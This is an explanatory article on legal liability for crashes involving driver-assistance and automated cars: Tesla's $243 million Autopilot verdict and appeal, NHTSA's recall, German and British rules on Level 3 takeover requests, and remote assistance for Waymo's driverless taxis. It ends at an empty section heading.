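In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a young woman's death in a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, George McGee, who had been reaching for his phone on the floor of his car, and 33% to Tesla. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought the total Tesla owed to about $243 million. Tesla has appealed.

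### What Autopilot leaves to the driver

Autopilot in McGee's 2019 Model S had two main parts. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed the car behind slower vehicles, and Autosteer kept the car in its lane. This made it a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout, decide where it was safe to use Autopilot, and brake for stop signs and red lights.

The car checked the driver's attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a message and then chimed. A driver who ignored enough of these alerts got a "strikeout", which disabled Autosteer for the rest of the drive. If the driver still did not take the wheel, the car turned on its hazard lights and slowed to a stop, so the driver was a backup human. In 2021 Tesla also began using a cabin camera, in cars that had one, to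 check whether the driver was watching the road.

Torque on the wheel shows that a hand is there, but it is weak evidence that anyone is looking at the road. Strikeouts were also easy to cancel by shifting into Park and back into Drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months, many less than ten minutes apart, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). He often pulled over, shifted gears this way, and carried on with Autopilot. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

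### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, McGee was driving in the dark on a two-lane rural road a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. He was approaching a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. The display showed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the pedal. In the next 66 seconds, he dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car ran through the junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who was seriously injured.

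McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible alert and never applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and showed a visual alert, but McGee was looking at the floor.

McGee was pressing the accelerator, which makes the case harder to classify than the Uber crash. Tesla argued that he was driving the car himself. But both sides agreed that Autopilot stays engaged while the driver presses the pedal by up to 20%, and that McGee did not press it further. He was controlling the speed while Autosteer steered. The two sides disagreed about whether the car's automatic braking was still available.

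In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. That evidence arguably helps the plaintiffs more, because it means the attention check was passing a driver who was feeling around on the floor for a phone.

### Three alleged defects

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on roads it wasn't designed for, monitored drivers poorly, and failed to brake or sound a warning for hazards it had detected.

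The first argument relied partly on Tesla's own manual, which said that Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it on county roads. In 2017 the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla did not reply. Cadillac already limited its system to mapped roads, which is known as geofencing. In response to the argument, Tesla said that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only the Cadillac CT6 had geofencing. It said Cadillac's system needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Tesla also cited SAE guidance that leaves the choice of when to use a Level 2 feature to the driver.

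Tesla said that checking for hands on the wheel was the usual way to monitor drivers, and that only four cars in 2019 used a camera to do it. This doesn't really answer the complaint about strikeouts, because Tesla didn't need a camera to make a lockout last longer than a stop at the roadside.

The plaintiffs' braking argument looks the weakest. Tesla said the detections came from "shadow mode", software that gathers data for future features and cannot brake or steer. Emergency braking in 2019 was designed to keep a car from hitting the back of a vehicle in its own lane. According to Tesla, braking for objects outside the lane would have caused more false alarms, and Uber had delayed its car's braking because of the same concern. Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any 2019 car that would have stopped, and says they never tried. This could matter on appeal because Tesla argues that it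 is entitled to a new trial if even one of the theories put to the jury lacked sufficient evidence.

McGee might have crashed even without Autopilot. The plaintiffs' experts, Alan Moore and Mary Cummings, conceded that phones distract drivers of ordinary cars too, and Moore accepted that some of those drivers run the same stop sign. Cummings had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than other drivers. Judge Beth Bloom still let the jury decide, because Florida law allows an injury to have several legal causes and McGee had testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision.

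The argument for causation is probably strongest for the lockout. Moore said that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. McGee had 23 of these in three months, so he would have had to change his habits or spend much of that time without Autosteer. Without it, he could still have dropped his phone, but he would have known that the car wasn't steering itself.

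### How the jury reached $243 million

The jury set the full compensation, and the court then reduced it to Tesla's share of the fault. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) gives the jury's figures, from which the reduced amount can be calculated.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million (33%) |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million (33%) |
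| All compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (all of it) |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

Some early reports, including Law360's, gave the verdict as $329 million because they added up the damages before dividing the fault. Tesla doesn't have to pay McGee's 67% share of the compensation, which is $86.43 million. Fortune (2025) reported that McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs and that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

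The split is in line with the experiments by Awad and colleagues, who worried that such juries would put too little pressure on manufacturers. In this case the pressure came from punitive damages, which make up 82% of what Tesla was ordered to pay. To award them, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The law firm Hanson Bridgett did not consider $200 million excessive for a company worth about a trillion dollars. That is 0.02% of the company's value, although the firm misplaced the decimal point and gave a figure a hundred times smaller.

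### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In a decision made public in February 2026, she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief for Tesla on 9 July, lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. NetChoice, a technology trade group that joined the brief, says the award wrongly applies today's standards to a 2019 car.

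The punitive damages are the part of the judgment most vulnerable on appeal. To award them against a carmaker, Florida requires "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". In February 2025 a state appeals court held in *Tesla v. Banner*, a case about another Autopilot crash, that the evidence didn't meet this test. The court described Autopilot as state of the art and compliant with industry standards. Bloom replied that *Banner* was at an earlier stage and apparently lacked evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

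Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury punished Tesla even though it found the driver primarily responsible. Those decisions aren't necessarily contradictory, because McGee endangered people on one road for about a minute, whereas Tesla's design choices affected every car it sold with Autopilot. But most of the industry had made similar choices, which is hard to reconcile with a punitive damages standard close to manslaughter.

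The court could also reduce the punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive award cut to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla argued after the trial that this cap applies to its own $42.57 million share of the compensation, which would limit punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to $170.28 million. If the cap applied to the full $129 million in compensation, it would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla also argued that the Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of its share, which would bring the total down to $85.14 million.

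### When a warning is enough

McGee testified that he knew it was his job to drive safely, even with Autopilot on. Tesla thought this should have ended the case, but Bloom explained in her pretrial order why it didn't. She treated the adequacy of the warnings and the safety of the design as separate questions.

A manufacturer doesn't have to warn people about an obvious danger. Tesla described the danger as driving without paying attention, which every driver knows about. Bloom described it as relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which is less obvious when the product is called Autopilot and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that it is safer than a human driver. A driver can know that he is responsible for the car and still be wrong about what it will do. McGee thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane and avoid crashes.

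Tesla used messages on the car's screen to tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The messages didn't mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The owner's manual clearly and repeatedly mentioned both, but McGee had never read it. Normally that would defeat the claim, since better wording can't help someone who doesn't read it. However, the manual was on the car's touchscreen, and Cummings testified that the warnings were hard to get to. The jury therefore had to decide whether Tesla was at fault for McGee not reading them.

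Under this approach, a warning should usually protect the manufacturer from a failure-to-warn claim if it describes what could happen and appears where drivers will see it, and if the company does not undermine it. Before McGee bought his car, Tesla released a commercial saying that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". No evidence showed that McGee had seen it, but whether a danger is obvious depends on what a reasonable person would think.

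Even a good warning may not excuse a bad design. Florida courts use two tests for a design defect:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

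Foreseeable inattention matters under both tests, but it doesn't automatically make a product defective. Manufacturers don't have to make the safest possible product or insure the public against every misuse. A plaintiff relying on the risk-utility test has to show what else the company could reasonably have done. The 1965 Restatement, an influential summary of American law, lets a seller assume that people will heed an adequate warning, but the 1998 version says that a warning does not replace a reasonably safe design.

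Tesla's best argument against stricter design duties is that they could lead to more deaths. If Autopilot makes most drivers safer on county roads, geofencing would remove that protection to restrain a few reckless people, and large verdicts might discourage new safety features. Tesla published figures that purported to show a large safety benefit, but the plaintiffs said the figures misrepresented the true accident rates.

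The argument is much weaker against a longer lockout, which would affect only drivers who keep ignoring the alerts. Tesla's records showed that McGee had already been inattentive, so the company didn't have to predict that he would be. It seems reasonable to expect a company with that information to do more than repeat the warning.

### Cases in which the driver answered alone

In a California case with a very different outcome, prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. On 29 December 2019 his Model S, with Autopilot on, left a freeway in Gardena at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation and later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution. According to evidence at an earlier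 hearing, the car had detected a hand on the wheel, but nobody had touched the brakes in the six minutes before the crash. As at Key Largo, a hand on the wheel was very weak evidence that the driver was watching the road.

The outcomes differed largely because of the kind of court. A criminal court decides whether the accused is guilty and can't assign a third of the guilt to an uncharged company. Rafaela Vasquez also faced criminal charges alone after the Uber crash. A civil jury can divide the fault, and under Florida law Tesla could be liable without being the main cause.

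Tesla has also won civil cases. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury rejected a claim by Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a kerb on Autopilot. That October, another California jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash. Marquette University Law School notes that the driver in that case had been drinking, and that *Benavides* was the first of these trials in which the victim was a third party. That probably helped the plaintiffs, because a company can argue that a driver accepted the risk by using Autopilot after a warning, but it can't argue that about a third party like Benavides Leon.

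Congress has passed no law on who pays when automated cars crash, so state law decides, as Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles* explains. One Florida verdict therefore doesn't settle the question in other states. Many cases also end without a verdict. Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

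A pending case may show how much a driver's use of the accelerator affects Tesla's liability. A Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. Her family sued Tesla and the driver (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). McGee had pressed his no more than 20% of the way, so the Texas family will probably find it harder to blame Autopilot.

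### The federal investigation and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation in August 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because they were unrelated or the data were inadequate. The other 467 fell into three groups:

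- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident.

At least 13 of the crashes were fatal. The crashes show that many drivers weren't supervising Autopilot, but these are counts rather than rates, so they don't show that it is more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA concluded that the system's controls "did not sufficiently ensure driver attention and appropriate use", while its ease of use and degree of control over the car encouraged people to trust it. Drivers of cars that Tesla had sold to the public were showing the same automation complacency that the NTSB found in Tempe.

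In December 2023, Tesla began recalling just over 2 million cars. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer off the highway, and suspended drivers' access to Autosteer for a week after repeated strikeouts. Cummings thought the update would probably have prevented the Key Largo crash, because McGee would probably have been suspended that day. The update did not limit Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

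NHTSA closed the main investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. The agency had learned of 20 crashes in updated cars. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional and that drivers could easily reverse it.

The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", because it suggests that the driver isn't in control. Other carmakers tend to use words like "assist". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Among millions of owners, a misunderstanding at that rate would affect a lot of cars.

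"Full Self-Driving", Tesla's more advanced package, still requires constant supervision in customers' cars, unlike the company's driverless taxis. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name in 2024. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" deceptively, and threatened to suspend its sales licence for 30 days. The department dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing there. Buyers are also suing over the company's self-driving claims, and Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. Tesla argues there is no proof that they all saw the statement at issue on its website.

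## German and British law on cars that ask the driver to take over

Unlike a Level 2 system such as Autopilot, a Level 3 car lets drivers look away until it asks them to take over. In the seconds after that request, a driver who is slow to respond may already be at fault in Germany, while in Britain the driver would normally still be immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The difference is mostly theoretical for now, because Britain's rules are not yet fully in force and the only two carmakers with German approval for Level 3, Mercedes-Benz and BMW, said in early 2026 that they were dropping it from their flagship models.

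### From the request to the stop

Mercedes' Drive Pilot was the first system approved under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers cars that steer and control their own speed on motorways. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised this to 130 km/h. In Germany, Drive Pilot can travel at up to 95 km/h when it is in the right-hand lane behind another vehicle.

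Under the regulation, the driver can switch the system on only if:

- the driver is belted in and available to take over;
- the road bans pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic;
- the weather and road conditions are suitable;
- the car has passed its self-check and its data recorder is working.

If any of these conditions lapses, the car generally has to issue a takeover request. CCAM Taxonomy's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives another example, in which emergency workers are directing traffic off a motorway after a crash. If the driver doesn't respond, the car goes through these steps:

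1. It shows a visual signal and adds a sound or a vibration. Anything the driver was watching on the car's own screen cuts out.
2. Within four seconds it makes the warning stronger, with a vibration if there wasn't one already.
3. It keeps driving in the meantime. It may slow down but should not stop unless the traffic requires it.
4. Ten seconds after the request at the earliest, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", switching on the hazard lights and braking to a halt, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It should choose the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be its own lane.
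5. It stays there until somebody moves it manually.

After asking the driver to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds for a response before it begins to stop, unless a severe failure allows it to begin at once. At 95 km/h it covers 264 metres in ten seconds and needs another 87 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s². The hazard may be less than ten seconds away. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching it. If a load falls off a lorry, the car makes the request only when it detects the load.

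The car must therefore be able to respond to emergencies while it waits for the driver to take over. If a collision is imminent, it must brake, with full force if necessary, even if braking will not prevent the impact. Uber's test car in Tempe braked hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether.

The person in a Level 3 car is a backup human, but the system still depends on them, so it has to check that they are available. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls, and at least two must have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Otherwise it issues a warning, followed within 15 seconds by a takeover request. Suppose a driver falls asleep at 95 km/h, the car uses all the time allowed before the request, and it starts braking ten seconds after the request. It will stop about a minute after the driver dozed off, some 1.5 kilometres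 down the road. Stopping is much better than carrying on indefinitely, but a car standing in a motorway lane is still a hazard, so the arrangement works well only if drivers nearly always respond.

### Hands on the wheel, and understanding the scene

Most drivers can take the wheel within ten seconds, but some take longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control. When the drivers had been monitoring the car, the median time was 4.6 seconds and the slowest response took about 26 seconds. When they had been reading, the median was 6.1 seconds and the slowest about 21. Some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry, since nobody was under time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton were still right to warn designers against relying on averages, because a car that allows only the median time gives half of drivers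 too little.

Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, pooled 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds, much shorter than in Eriksson and Stanton's study. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, and more slowly if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. Many of the experiments involved an urgent hazard, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

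Drivers can take over quickly, however, before they understand the traffic around them. In a 2018 simulator study, Vogelpohl and colleagues found that 90% of distracted drivers had switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds, but that they took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirrors and the speedometer. In a 2017 laboratory study by Lu, Coster and de Winter, 34 people watched animated traffic for 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the scene. Their accuracy in placing the other cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after six seconds may know that there is a car in the next lane but not how fast it is approaching.

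More warning time might not solve this. Weaver and DeLucia (2022) combined 51 experiments and found clear evidence that distraction makes takeovers worse, particularly if the other task uses the same mental resources as driving. They found weak evidence that shorter warnings do harm, but still recommended giving drivers more time. Nearly all this research comes from simulators, where participants expect something to happen, so a driver whose last 200 trips passed without a request might well do worse.

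Regulation 157 partly addresses the problem. After a request, a hand on the wheel ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, usually from the direction of their gaze or head. This is stricter than Autopilot's check at Key Largo, which needed only a hand on the wheel. But a driver can also switch the system off before understanding the scene, by steering firmly or by braking with a hand on the wheel. And a camera can't detect what a driver who is looking at the road has noticed.

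### Germany: free to look away, but still the driver

Germany has had rules for Level 3 since June 2017, more than three years before Regulation 157 gave carmakers a standard for approval. Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, the German road traffic act, whoever activates the system remains the driver even while the car steers itself. Drivers may turn away from the traffic and the controls if they stay alert enough to take over. According to a Bundestag paper on the law, turning away at Level 2, with only an assistance system running, can still count as negligence.

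Under German law, the driver must take over *unverzüglich*, meaning without culpable delay, when the car asks. They must also do so if they notice, or obvious circumstances ought to make them notice, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. A driver who sees police waving traffic off the motorway, for example, can't wait for the car to ask. This limits the permission to look away, because a court might later decide that something was obvious to anyone who had glanced up.

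The act requires the car to give the driver "sufficient" time but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The ten-second figure comes from Regulation 157. The consumer federation vzbv had criticised the draft in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) for not defining a timely request. With a fixed period, drivers would have known how long they had, though it might also have encouraged them to use all of it.

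Germany's parliament left the existing system of compensation in place, as the reinsurer Gen Re noted at the time. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains how that system applies to Level 3. The car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable for damage even when not at fault. The only exception is *force majeure*, which generally doesn't include software failure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The act also doubles the cap on compensation for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated system causes the harm.

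The driver is also liable, but only if at fault. German law presumes fault, so the driver has to prove that they took proper care. A mandatory data recorder stores when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. These entries can show whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of impact, but they are less useful for showing whether a driver who had been asked to take over was ignoring the request or still working out what was happening.

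This arrangement helps victims because they don't have to prove a fault in the software. Insurers can try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the research service reports that they often fail because they can't prove a specific breach and have limited access to the car's data. A new EU directive on product liability should make recovery easier, because it explicitly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

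### Britain: immunity until the time runs out

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, ministers may authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. A Level 2 car can't pass that test. While an authorised system is on, the law treats the person in the driving seat as a "user-in-charge" rather than the driver, because they are in a position to control the car but aren't controlling it.

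Under *Part 2 Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car is driven, for example if it speeds or runs a red light. This immunity doesn't cover the user's condition or qualifications, so they can still be guilty of an offence if they are drunk or unlicensed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or users who tamper with the car to make the system work where it shouldn't. Someone who switches the system on when the car is obviously in a dangerous state commits a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if the car kills somebody.

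A takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, starts a period in which the user must assume control. The Act doesn't fix the length of this period. Ministers must set requirements meant to ensure that the period is long enough, that the car keeps driving safely throughout, and that people with disabilities can perceive the request. A second signal marks the end of the period, when the user's immunity also ends.

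Prosecutors still have to prove an offence after a user loses immunity, and the Act doesn't attribute everything the car does to the user. The Act also requires the car to deal safely with a user who never responds. If a breach of that requirement leads to the offence, the user stays immune even after the period for taking over has ended. The user only has to present enough evidence to raise this defence, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A user relying on the basic immunity has to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period hadn't ended, so the timing data would matter in Britain too.

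Unlike German law, the Act doesn't make the immunity depend on the user noticing obvious trouble. A user who fails to see the police waving is still immune if the car never asked for help. This puts more of the burden on the company behind the car, which seems fair if the company has told people they don't need to watch.

That company is the "authorised self-driving entity". It has to be financially sound and keep the car up to the standard for authorisation. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the company as primarily responsible for offences, but it faces regulatory penalties rather than a conviction for careless driving in the user's place. Ministers can also suspend its authorisation if the car commits a traffic violation. There are separate offences for hiding or falsifying safety information.

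An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. An insurer may refuse to pay policyholders who are hurt because they altered the software or failed to install a safety-critical update.

Much of the 2024 Act still needs detailed regulations. The section defining the user-in-charge was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, according to a note in the August 2024 text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Ministers can't authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half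 of 2027. In May 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency was still maintaining a page on the list of self-driving vehicles kept under the 2018 law. It is therefore unlikely that anyone has used the new immunity yet.

### A crash seven seconds after the request

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h while its driver reads a book. It detects roadworks and asks the driver to take over within ten seconds. Seven seconds and 185 metres later, the driver has looked up but hasn't touched the controls, and the car hits a road worker. Assume the British rules are fully in force.

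In both countries an insurer pays the worker first, without waiting for anyone to settle whether the driver or the software was to blame.

In Germany the driver must show that seven seconds was not a culpable delay. The car's ten-second wait helps their case but doesn't settle it, because the law requires them to take over without culpable delay rather than within ten seconds. Eriksson and Stanton's results would also help, since seven seconds is not far above the median for people who had been reading. If the driver had heard the alarm and finished the page first, they would probably lose. A criminal court would also consider negligence, but prosecutors would have to prove it. In Britain the driver is immune from prosecution for the car's driving, because three of the ten seconds remained.

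Changing the timing changes the British answer more than the German one.

| What happened | Driver in Germany | Driver in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Crash at 7 seconds, no response yet | Presumed at fault in a civil claim; may show that the delay was reasonable | Immune from driving offences |
| Driver takes over at 5 seconds and crashes at 7 | Presumed at fault; may show that they drove with due care | Immune only if the crash results from something the car did earlier and the driver then drove as a careful and competent driver would |
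| Crash at 12 seconds, still no response | Much harder to show due care | Immunity over, unless the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response led to the offence |

The second row shows a problem with British law. A driver who does nothing until the crash keeps the simplest form of immunity, but loses it by grabbing the wheel at five seconds without understanding the scene. The law does protect a careful driver who takes over in a hopeless situation. But a user who knew these rules and cared only about avoiding prosecution might wait longer than is safe.

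The manufacturer may be responsible in every version of this case, because Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions while it is driving, including after it has asked the driver to take over. A car that hits a visible road worker seven seconds after that request has probably failed to meet this requirement, however slow the driver was.

### Promises to accept the blame

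Some carmakers have offered to take responsibility. Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes made a similar promise about Drive Pilot in 2022, according to press reports. Philip Koopman, an automated vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2023 that the Mercedes promise covered little more than defects in its product, for which the company could already be liable.

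The disagreement matters most in the seconds after the car asks the driver to take over. If the car crashes seven seconds after the request, the parties would dispute whether the system or the driver was at fault, and a carmaker's general promise to answer for its system doesn't settle that. The carmaker can reimburse the driver for damages, but the driver would still have to serve any prison sentence, and German law would still presume that the driver was at fault. The British scheme is more dependable because it gives the company legal duties and the driver a defence in court, whether or not the company has made a public promise.

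### Why the carmakers retreated

Drive Pilot and BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which worked at up to 60 km/h, each cost about €6,000 extra. Nobody has published how many customers bought them. Mercedes announced in January 2026 that the new S-Class would not have Level 3 for now, and BMW then said it would remove the feature from the 7 Series. The Bundestag's Research Services, citing press reports, give high costs and low demand as the reasons. BMW also pointed to expensive sensors and computers and the limited conditions in which drivers could use the system.

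Greenberg Traurig, an American law firm, says instead that some carmakers retreated from Level 3 because of the liability risk at handovers. It doesn't name them, and neither German company gave that reason. Cost and demand seem enough to explain the decision, since customers were paying €6,000 for a system that let them read while following another car in the slow lane. Liability could still have contributed indirectly, because a company that has to answer for the driving will restrict the system to conditions it is confident about, which makes the system less attractive.

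Mercedes is concentrating on what it calls Level 2++, which can do more of the driving in more places, including city streets and country roads. The driver, however, must again supervise the car and bear much of the legal risk. This may suit customers and manufacturers, but it relies on the kind of constant attention that failed in Tempe and Key Largo.

Other companies still see a market for cars that let drivers look away from the road. General Motors said in October 2025 that it would offer this feature in the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, and Ford announced the same target year in January 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 cars in December 2025, for limited roads and speeds. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane-keeping system from Regulation 157 if it had already been approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving. Higher speeds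 would make Level 3 more useful but a slow response more dangerous. At 130 km/h, the maximum under Regulation 157, a car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds it gives the driver to take over.

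## Driverless taxis with remote staff

Unlike a Level 3 car, a driverless taxi has nobody in the driving seat to rely on, so it must be able to stop safely by itself. The companies that run these taxis keep staff in distant offices to help cars that are stuck or can't determine how to proceed. For most of a journey, such a worker is at most a backup human, but the worker is required if the car has stopped and won't move until somebody responds to its request for help. The best-known failure of such a taxi involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023, and the company received the penalties.

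### Advice and steering

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a data link. In remote assistance, the car sends a person a question or a proposed manoeuvre, the person answers, and the car continues to drive itself. An industry consortium set out the difference in a 2023 guide. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), written for a company that runs driverless trucks, summarises it. In that summary, the remote worker may offer information or advice, but only the vehicle's software determines how to carry out a suggestion safely.

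The distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it matters mainly because of delay. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the car receives the driver's commands late as well. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, suggests that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels four metres in that time. An adviser who tells a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag can usually be a second late without doing harm.

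### What happens when a Waymo asks for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, described its remote staff in a letter to Senator Markey on 17 February 2026. The staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for trouble. A car sends a request when it meets something ambiguous and more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed. Software passes the request to an available worker with the right certification. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is empty or clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the worker then returns to a common pool.

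The worker can answer the question or suggest a path but can't steer or brake. The car can reject the suggestion or delay following it, as one did in a Waymo video when a cyclist was about to cross the proposed route. The one exception is when a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained worker can then prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo wrote in February that nobody had used this tool outside training.

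Waymo (2024) compared the arrangement to phoning a friend. The car stays in control while it waits for a remote worker to answer, and it keeps acting on what its sensors detect. It resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers. If it loses the connection, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If a remote worker faints, the car should therefore be delayed but not crash.

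A worker who gives the wrong answer is more dangerous. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the NTSB found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All the companies had assured the senator that their cars would reject dangerous advice. That assurance is plausible when the worker suggests a path, because the car can check for obstacles, but much weaker when the worker supplies a fact the car requested because it couldn't determine it.

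Waymo's refusal to let remote staff drive its cars can also cause delays in an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo at a shooting in Austin, Texas. He needed about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute more, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated system and drive into a parking garage.

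Waymo told the Senate that about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one worker for every 43 vehicles. It withheld the exact ratio as confidential. Some of the fleet is always parked or charging, so each worker must have fewer than 43 moving cars. About half of the remote workers are in the United States and half are in the Philippines.

### Tesla's monitors and remote drivers

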